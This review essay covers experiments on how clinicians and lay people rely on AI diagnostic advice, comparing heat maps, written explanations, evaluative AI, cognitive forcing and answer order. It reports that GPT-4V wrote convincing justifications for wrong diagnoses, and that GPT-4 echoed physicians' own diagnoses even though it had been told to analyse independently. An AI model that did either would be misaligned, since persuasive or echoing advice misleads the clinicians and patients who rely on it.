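The biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard ones improved it, and the heat maps made little difference to either effect. With the biased model, accuracy fell about two points less among clinicians who saw heat maps, but Healthcare Dive reported that this difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell mainly because clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have (lower specificity).

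The heat maps had shown that something was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one from a patient without pneumonia. The colours cover the collar bones, ribs and spine, because the model was estimating the patient's age from features such as bone density. Pneumonia affects the lungs, so the model was relying on areas that couldn't show the disease. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly, but "this was surprisingly not the case".

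Like the neurosurgeons Jin and colleagues tested, the clinicians had to work out for themselves what the colours meant. A clinician can recognise a coloured spine as a sign that the model is basing its prediction on the patient's age only if they know that bones reveal age and that a model can learn to use such clues. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. Someone unaware of this may see colours in the wrong place and conclude only that the map is crude. The prediction wouldn't necessarily have seemed strange either, because pneumonia is common in people over 80.

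The researchers suggested that training might help, and that written explanations might work better than images. A sentence such as "this prediction depends mainly on signs of the patient's age" would be easier to understand. But someone would first have to discover that the model was relying on those signs, and a hospital that knew this would do better to withdraw the model.

These results show that an explanation can fail as a safeguard, but clinicians with heat maps did no worse than those without, so we can't conclude that the maps made wrong outputs more convincing. The clinicians also saw only six cases with AI advice, in a web survey. Someone who worked with the same model for months might notice that its maps kept marking the bones of elderly patients.

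### Written explanations and lay people

Xu and colleagues found a clearer case of explanations increasing harm. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, with and without AI. The AI, an image-recognition model, classified ten of each person's photographs correctly and two incorrectly.

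Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw a heat map, and a third saw similar images with the same diagnosis. The fourth group saw a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images. GPT-4V was explaining another model's prediction, so when that prediction was wrong, GPT-4V gave reasons for a wrong answer.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy, all cases | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
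|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives the same results for written explanations, a gain of about 13 points and a loss of about 21. The types of explanation rank in the same order in every column, so those that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations simply made people follow the AI more.

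The differences between the types are less certain than the table suggests. Their overall effects on accuracy did not differ significantly. Xu and colleagues found that written explanations caused a significantly larger loss than the bare prediction when the AI was wrong, but they estimated the extra loss at 4.8 points in their statistical model, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

Anyone who looked only at the first column would choose written explanations. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points where the AI was right and took away 6.5 where it was wrong, and the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a less accurate AI, the two effects would cancel out when the AI was right in a proportion *p* of cases, where:

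4.8 × *p* = 6.5 × (1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 0.58

Written explanations would raise lay people's total accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time, but would also make them more likely to follow its mistakes. Whether that is a good trade depends on the mistakes. Someone who mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma may have an anxious week and an unnecessary appointment, but someone who makes the opposite error may not see a doctor until the cancer has spread. Total accuracy counts both errors equally, and most of the improvement with AI in this experiment came from recognising harmless moles.

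Lay people were also poor at telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated how correct and how informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was of low quality, people did 11.7 points better with a written explanation than with a heat map. They would presumably also have followed similarly poor explanations to a wrong answer. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

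One example shows why the errors were hard to catch. The image model had labelled an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation supported the label with the claim that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, and a lay reader could see in the photograph that the mole was somewhat uneven, but wouldn't know how uneven a benign mole can be. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but often cited ones that were ambiguous or only partly present. A lay reader who carefully checked such an explanation against the photograph could easily become more convinced by it.

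When the AI was wrong, written explanations also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. This matters outside an experiment because people who feel sure about a mole may not ask a doctor, even if they are wrong.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. GPT-4V is also well out of date, and a current model's explanation might describe the signs as ambiguous or contradict the prediction it was meant to support, so the size of the effect may not apply to current systems. But a more accurate model's explanations for its remaining mistakes could be just as convincing, and lay readers would have no more knowledge of moles to help them notice the errors.

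### Physicians who resisted errors and good advice

In the second experiment by Xu and colleagues, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, without a list of options. The AI was right in about 79% of cases.

Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by about two points at most, whatever kind of explanation they saw. The physicians seemed to gain most from the bare prediction, which raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points for written explanations. However, this difference was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval in the preprint runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of written explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations held physicians back.

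Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall" because physicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form an opinion. The theory is sensible, but the physicians' scores support it less than they seem to.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. Wrong advice reduces accuracy only when it turns a right answer into a wrong one, so it could not reduce theirs by much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled, but her score would have stayed the same. The lay people were right on about 70% of photographs without AI, so wrong advice could reduce their accuracy much more.

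The physicians also ignored a lot of good advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, but they would have scored about 79% by always copying the AI's prediction. Their accuracy rose to about 60% when the researchers counted all three diagnoses, so they often listed the AI's answer without putting it first. Their resistance to the AI's errors may therefore have been part of a general reluctance to follow it. It is unclear from such low accuracy whether they rejected wrong advice more often than right advice.

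For a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This is better evidence that experience matters, because the task was the same, but one of the measures behind it is weak. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they gave no right answers in cases where the AI was wrong, and this was 6.7 percentage points more common among students.

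People can meet that definition without deferring. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right in each case would have about a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting two particular cases wrong. For a lay person with a 70% chance of being right, it would be 9% (0.3 × 0.3). The same problem affects another of the study's findings, that deferential people had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice, because less skilled people get more cases wrong and so will meet the definition more often.

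Written explanations did have one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy much better with them (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This held even when the AI was wrong. A primary care physician who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist, which could help patients even if her own diagnoses don't improve.

The physicians were also less resistant if they saw the prediction and written explanation before giving their own answer. The share who met the definition of deferential was 19 percentage points higher in that case.

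### How far expertise protects

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) found that wrong advice could considerably harm physicians' diagnostic reasoning. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary reference sources. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

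Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers on the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% when some of the advice was flawed. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss in those cases was probably larger, averaging about 28 points if the errors didn't affect the other cases.

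The doctors didn't have to look at the advice, but about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A short course on the weaknesses of language models evidently didn't protect them, though the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped a little.

The conflict with Xu's results is probably smaller than it looks. Doctors in the Pakistani trial by Qazi and colleagues scored well when the advice was sound, so bad advice had a lot of room to lower their scores. Xu and colleagues also compared predictions with and without explanations, while every recommendation in the Pakistani trial came from a fluent language model. The trial therefore shows that doctors follow wrong advice of this kind, but not how much the fluency contributed. A bare list of wrong diagnoses might have misled them just as often.

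An experiment with radiologists suggests that an explanation might make a wrong output more convincing. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 incorrect.

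| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestion was only a category on a scale, so people can rely far too much on a recommendation even without an explanation. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. The drop from the first column to the second probably overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions may have raised the first-column scores above what the radiologists would have scored alone.

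Gaube and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern with chest X-rays. They gave radiologists and less specialised physicians diagnostic advice, some of it wrong, and labelled it as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Human experts had written all of it. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, while the other physicians did not. But wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whichever label it carried. The radiologists' scepticism about AI affected their opinion of the advice more clearly than their decisions, so a doctor who says she distrusts AI may still follow its advice.

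In a later experiment, Gaube and colleagues (2023) varied the explanation by marking the relevant area on only some X-rays. Physicians were most accurate when the advice came with a mark and an AI label, and those who weren't specialists in reading X-rays benefited most. But all the advice was correct, so the marks could have produced this gain just by making the advice more persuasive. In that case, they would do harm when the advice was wrong.

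Treatment decisions show a similar difference between junior and senior staff. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave clinicians a system that recommended insulin doses and explained them, using rules that senior specialists had helped to write. With its help, junior clinicians chose significantly more accurate doses, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups became more confident, so the senior clinicians gained confidence without much improvement in accuracy to justify it.

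The evidence that expertise reduces over-reliance is fairly consistent. In the 2026 breast imaging simulation *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, more advanced training was associated with about 91% lower odds of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary information. The study included only 20 trainee radiologists, so that figure is very imprecise. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often.

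There is much less evidence that expertise reduces the persuasion that an explanation adds. An experiment could show this only by giving experts and novices wrong advice, both with and without reasons, on a task the experts can do well. Xu's comparison of physicians and students comes closest, but its task was not one the physicians could do well. The radiologists whom Spitzer and colleagues tested could do their task, and they adopted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with its full reasoning as without. This is some evidence that written reasoning doesn't mislead specialists more than a bare answer does, but the study had no lay people for comparison.

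Expertise also has to match the task. A primary care physician with years of experience may have seen very few cases of a rare skin lymphoma, so she may judge a written explanation of that diagnosis more like an informed lay person than like a dermatologist.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

The most favourable result for explanations comes from specialists working in their own field. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate on average when they saw explanations as well as an AI's diagnosis. The researchers trained the system on images in which dermatologists had marked the features they use to tell melanomas from harmless moles. For each new image, the system named the features it detected and showed where they were.

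A dermatologist can quickly check such an explanation by looking for the feature at the marked spot, and she knows how much that feature matters. GPT-4V's explanations for lay people cited similar signs, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, but the readers couldn't judge how much asymmetry was too much. GPT-4V's explanations were also generated to justify another model's prediction, while the dermatologists' system had learned to detect the features it named.

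Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so the gain is roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Some of it may have come from looking twice, because they saw the explanations in a second round, with the same images they had already diagnosed using the AI without explanations. But a second look doesn't guarantee a gain, since the neurosurgeons Jin and colleagues tested also saw the explanation last and hardly improved.

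In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a study of the system's forerunner, explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the AI. Those results alone could have meant either better decisions or more over-reliance. The later accuracy gain makes over-reliance less likely, but average accuracy can rise even if people follow more wrong advice, as it did with Xu's lay participants.

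The later study also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. Their eyes stopped at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the system and when the mole was complex, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. This suggests that many of them did not simply accept a diagnosis that conflicted with their own. Eye tracking can't show whether the extra effort went into testing the system's reasons or making sense of them.

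## Ways of giving support other than defending one answer

In most experiments, the explanations defend an answer the AI has already given. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that this arrangement is the problem and that better explanations won't fix it.

Miller compares two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller described them at a talk, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster. The audience's response isn't evidence that Prudence leads to better decisions, since people often like forms of support that don't help them.

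Miller's argument starts from research by Klein and colleagues (2007), who found that experts make decisions by using intuition to narrow a problem down to a few likely explanations, then examining these one at a time. Good decision makers look for evidence against each explanation as well as for it. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning, in which someone notices something puzzling, thinks of hypotheses that would explain it, and judges how plausible each one is.

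A recommendation interrupts this process by putting the machine's hypothesis first. The doctor was asking why her patient is ill, and now she must also ask why the system gave its answer. The explanation mostly helps with the second question. If she suspects a different illness, she gets little help in testing her idea. Even an explanation of why the system chose pneumonia over heart failure only gives her reasons to favor pneumonia. Miller thinks this encourages fixation, in which people seek support for one hypothesis and neglect the others.

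Miller's alternative is "evaluative AI". The person decides which options to examine, and the system supplies evidence for and against each one, usually without recommending any. The system can also narrow a long list to a few likely options.

One study that Miller cites seems to me to support Miller's argument only in part. Rudolph (2003) observed trainee anaesthetists diagnosing a problem. Those who fixated on their initial idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Having one hypothesis early did no harm if people tested it, so showing a recommendation with the evidence against it might work as well as showing no recommendation.

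### One patient, two designs

Take the 70-year-old woman whose fever and confusion come from meningitis. A system that recommends and explains would show "urinary infection" and only the findings that support it. In an evaluative design, her doctor could open each diagnosis she was considering and see something like this:

| Possible diagnosis | Evidence for | Evidence against, or missing |
|---|---|---|
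| Urinary infection | White cells in urine, fever, confusion | No pain on passing urine; many healthy older women have white cells in their urine |
| Meningitis | Fever, confusion, severe headache | Nobody has recorded whether her neck is stiff |
| Pneumonia | Fever, fast breathing | Clear chest X-ray |

The doctor now has a reason to doubt the urinary infection and something to check at the bedside. But if she had thought only of a urinary infection, she might never have opened the entry for meningitis, so it matters that the system can highlight likely options. In Miller's own example, a system for skin lesions narrows seven diagnoses to three and lists the findings for and against each. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of possible skin cancers.

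Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculated the strength of each piece of evidence with a formula called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose white cells appear in the urine of 90% of feverish older women who have a urinary infection and 45% of those who don't. The ratio is 2, so the weight, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, is +1. If 10% of the women with a urinary infection have a severe headache, compared with 40% of the others, the headache has a weight of −2. Together the findings have a weight of −1, which halves the odds of a urinary infection, for example from 2:1 to 1:1.

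Adding weights like this is correct only if the findings are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. Fever and a fast pulse tend to occur together, so adding both would count some of the evidence twice.

Miller proposes this design for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Recommendations may be better for decisions made in large numbers. Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options will probably take more mental effort.

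### Tests of evaluative AI

Le and colleagues asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They chose the houses so that their model was wrong about half of them.

| | Recommendation with evidence for it | Evidence for the model's answer, with the answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices, no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
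| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person gives and the actual outcome, so it rewards confidence only when the person is right. People who saw evidence on all three prices had the best score and took no longer than people who were given a recommendation.

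Compared with a recommendation, it reduced over-reliance by about 20.6 percentage points and increased under-reliance by about 6.6. That is a good exchange when the model is wrong half the time. If people reacted in the same way to a model that was right in a proportion *p* of cases, and every wrong answer they avoided became a right one, the two effects would cancel out when:

6.6 × *p* = 20.6 × (1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 0.76

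If a model is right more often than that, a recommendation would produce more correct answers. The true figure is probably lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price still has to choose between two others.

Evidence can also mislead people when the system makes no recommendation. In a follow-up with different participants, all the model's evidence about one house favoured a medium price, and it counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Hiding the model's answer did not prevent the error because the mistake was in the evidence.

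*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI. In Germany, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. In the evaluative version, they could click to see SHAP weights, with written summaries, for and against a high income. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without AI and 0.173 for people who saw only the AI's estimate. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The differences between groups could easily be due to chance, because each person made only four estimates. The evaluative group took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with about 41 for people who saw only the AI's estimate. Only 63% of the evaluative group opened all the evidence every time.

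The kind of mistakes people make can change even when their overall accuracy barely does. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such a change using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they need before they say yes. Imagine two doctors who each see 100 patients with an infection and 100 without. The first detects 69 of the infections and raises 31 false alarms. The second, who needs more evidence, detects 50 and raises 16 false alarms. They make 138 and 134 correct decisions, and by the theory's measure they are equally good at telling the patients apart, but the first misses 31 infections and the second misses 50.

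Benk and Miller gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI, and the difference was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

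The shift to a lower standard, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", isn't always harmful. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a push towards saying yes may have corrected some of their caution. Such a push could lead to more false accusations in a forensic investigation, Benk and Miller's example, but to fewer missed cases of sepsis. They also conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle.

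The case for evaluative AI still rests more on theory than on results. Miller was a co-author on both experiments that favour it, and the one independent experiment found no gain. All three tested lay people on low-stakes tasks, though the design is meant for experts who are accountable for their decisions. In one experiment with physicians, described with the evidence on sepsis, a single recommendation did better than a list of options to avoid.

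### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing keeps the recommendation but makes it harder to accept without thinking. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors about to settle on a diagnosis too quickly. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people rarely examine each AI explanation but form a general impression of how competent the AI is. If so, a better explanation won't help much unless something makes people examine it.

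In one study, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers with explanations, but it was wrong on a quarter of the meals because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. If it overlooked the rice, for example, participants could have noticed by comparing its list of ingredients with the photograph.

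Buçinca and colleagues tried three forms of cognitive forcing. In one, participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain.

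| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, people still did much worse than they would have done without AI. Their overall score did not improve, so they must have done worse on meals where the AI was right. The averages imply that their score on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Cognitive forcing seems to have made people rely on the AI less without making them much better at knowing when to follow it.

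The systems with cognitive forcing also took more effort to use, and participants rated them as more complex. Average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system again were slightly lower, though not significantly. Across all the designs that used AI, the people who trusted or liked the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A hospital that chose an interface based on staff preferences could therefore easily pick the one that protects patients least.

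The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so the difference appeared only in the harder task of also choosing the best replacement. A design like this may be most helpful to people who are already inclined to think carefully.

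For Miller, cognitive forcing only makes Bluster pause before speaking, because people still get evidence about just the one option that the AI prefers.

### Whether the clinician or the AI answers first

Asking clinicians to answer before they see the AI's prediction should protect their judgement from its influence, but it also gives them an answer to defend and can lead them to under-rely on the AI. Xu and colleagues found that physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its prediction before giving their own. According to Le and colleagues, studies by Fogliato and colleagues (2022) and others found that radiologists who answered first used the AI's advice less, even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

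*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared showing 70 US physicians an AI system's analysis before or after they gave their own. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients, using a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw its analysis first. Others answered using ordinary reference sources, pasted their answers into the system and could then revise them. The system also produced a table comparing the physician's diagnoses with its own, including criticisms of both. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

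Physicians scored 75% with ordinary sources, 82% when they saw GPT-4's analysis as a second opinion, and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the last two scores was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). GPT-4 alone scored close to 90%.

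One reason may be that GPT-4 was also influenced by the information it received first. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in the conversation. In a sample of cases, GPT-4's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it analysed the same cases without a physician's answers.

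This undermines the purpose of a second opinion. A physician who sees her own diagnoses on the AI's list will naturally take that as confirmation, but the system may have partly copied them from her. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same problem in its title. A developer could avoid it by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answers, since telling it to ignore them evidently isn't enough.

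The trial is weaker evidence on over-reliance because GPT-4 was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians who copied it would have scored well. After seeing GPT-4's second opinion, physicians improved their diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. In the 2026 journal version, Everett and colleagues credit the gain to the collaborative design, because an earlier trial with the same cases and unmodified GPT-4 had found no significant improvement. That explanation is plausible, but the two trials had different participants, so settling the question would require a trial that randomly assigned physicians to the plain or the customised version.

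Many clinicians don't use language models in either of these orders. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through difficult cases. Without instructions, they mostly used a chatbot to look up facts or confirm an idea, scanning its output for one useful detail. Five had instructions to write a referral note to a specialist and then give the note to the chatbot, and they engaged more deeply with its output. Writing the note made them set out their own view of the case first, as cognitive forcing would, but it was a task they already did at work. The study was small and didn't measure accuracy.

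Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models, published in January 2026, Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also includes respect for users' own decisions. These principles are too broad to settle whether a doctor should see one diagnosis or evidence on three, or whether she should give her own answer before seeing the AI's.

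### Research papers and the record on similar cases

Doctors who doubt a colleague's suggestion often ask what research supports it. *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that lets clinicians check AI advice in a similar way. It used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to find published research for and against an AI's suggestion. The researchers tried it with clinicians from three areas of medicine and judged the approach promising, but a prototype study can't show whether patients would get better treatment.

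A clinical trial is useful here because its results don't depend on the model. SHAP weights can show that a high lactate raised a patient's risk score, but a trial can show whether the suggested treatment helps people with a high lactate. The doctor still has to judge whether her patient resembles the people in the trial. She also has to read the trial, but participants in the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues usually didn't open the links they were given.

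Another kind of outside evidence is the system's accuracy on similar cases. The hypothetical sepsis system was right for about 90% of all patients but only half of transplant patients, so a doctor treating a transplant patient needs the lower figure. Someone still has to decide which cases count as similar.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) automated this decision. The study used a model that predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, and the researchers trained a decision tree to predict when that model would be wrong. A decision tree sorts cases into groups using a series of simple questions, such as whether someone is over 50 or has a degree. The researchers then calculated how often the model had been right about each group. A participant might see that the AI was right 80% of the time overall and 82.5% of the time for similar people.

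In the experiment, 272 participants each judged 40 people's incomes and learned after every judgement whether they were right. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

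Only the participants who saw the record on similar people or the AI's confidence did significantly better than those without AI. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) apply these results to medicine in *Beyond Confidence Scores*. They note that stating overall accuracy, which they call the most common approach in practice, didn't improve decisions, while showing the record on similar cases did.

That summary is fair but incomplete. The record did only about two points better than a stated overall accuracy, and Behzad and colleagues don't report a direct test of that difference. An ordinary confidence figure did at least as well and is easier to produce. Both groups were also only slightly more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 80%.

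The original results give only weak support to Gurney and colleagues' further claim that the record was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the AI's eight errors so that the figures gave a useful warning for four and false reassurance for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who saw the record or the confidence figure followed fewer of the errors that came with a warning but more of those that came with false reassurance. The record seemed slightly less harmful than the confidence figure in the falsely reassuring cases, but the difference wasn't significant.

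The value of a record on similar cases therefore depends on how the cases are grouped. If the decision tree had put transplant patients in the same group as everyone else, a doctor treating one would see a reassuring 90% when she needed a warning. The participants were also lay people guessing incomes, and nobody has shown that clinicians would respond the same way.

### Reasoning cues

All these designs put several kinds of information on one screen, so an experiment that measures only the final decision can't show what effect each piece had. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose studying the pieces separately. They call each one a reasoning cue and classify it by how it affects an expert's thinking, without assuming that it is meant to get a recommendation accepted or rejected.

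They observed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while deciding how to treat four complicated patients with sepsis. For each patient, a model searched past hospital records for the 100 most similar patients and used them to produce eight types of cue. The researchers identified eleven ways in which cues influenced the physicians, including these:

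| Cue | Example | What some physicians did |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual feature | A history of heart valve disease | Looked for other evidence to resolve a contradiction |
| Moderate risk score | The patient is as likely as not to need drugs to raise her blood pressure | Gave a little fluid to see how she responded |
| Mention of a treatment | Diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid | Considered a treatment they might have passed over |
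| Colleagues' choices | Very few doctors chose this plan for similar patients | Reconsidered their own plan |
| No difference in predicted outcome | The options carry similar risks | Followed their usual practice with more confidence |

A cue could be useful even when the physician disagreed with the system. One patient's record mentioned valve disease, which would be a reason to give less fluid, but her latest heart scan showed none. Five physicians saw a cue that flagged the valve disease as unusual. Four of them looked into the conflict and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the system would have suggested. Under a standard measure of reliance, this would count as rejecting the AI, even though the cue had helped them reason. But a list of the features that made a patient typical, which resembles an ordinary feature-importance explanation, had no visible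 influence on anyone.

Cues can also influence people without giving them any reasons. For a man with worsening breathing, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw diuretics mentioned on the screen considered using them, and nine of those 12 used them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. The mention may have been a helpful reminder, but mentioning a poor treatment might have led physicians to consider it just as easily. The study did not measure which decisions were better.

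Comparisons of outcomes need particular care. If similar patients who received less treatment survived more often, they may have been less ill to begin with. Differences in treatment can also mislead, as when the pneumonia model linked asthma to a lower risk of death because patients with asthma had received more intensive care. Some physicians chose between plans by comparing predicted outcomes, so a misleading comparison could change a patient's treatment even if the system never made a recommendation.

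The physicians saw little use for cues when guidelines already specified what to do, such as starting antibiotics promptly. They were more interested in help with decisions on which experts differ, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw treatment. Several also wanted to form their own impression before seeing what the system had flagged as unusual. One said she would at first treat a patient with a flagged heart rate like any other patient, and think harder about the heart rate only if things weren't going well.

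## What domain experts add to an AI system

An expert can improve on an AI system's answers only if they have information it lacks or make different mistakes. In the study of reasoning cues, for example, the physicians who checked a warning about valve disease against the patient's latest heart scan added a finding that the warning had left out.

An expert may know facts that the system never receives. For example, the call screener in Allegheny County knew that a father in the records was in jail. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, call this information asymmetry and point out that the system may also have information the person lacks. A driving assistance system, for instance, may use laser sensors that detect things the driver can't see.

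An expert and an AI system may make different errors even when they have the same information. Lebovitz and colleagues observed chest radiologists who looked at the same scans as their AI tool. The radiologists caught some of the tool's mistakes and, from its marks, discovered some of their own.

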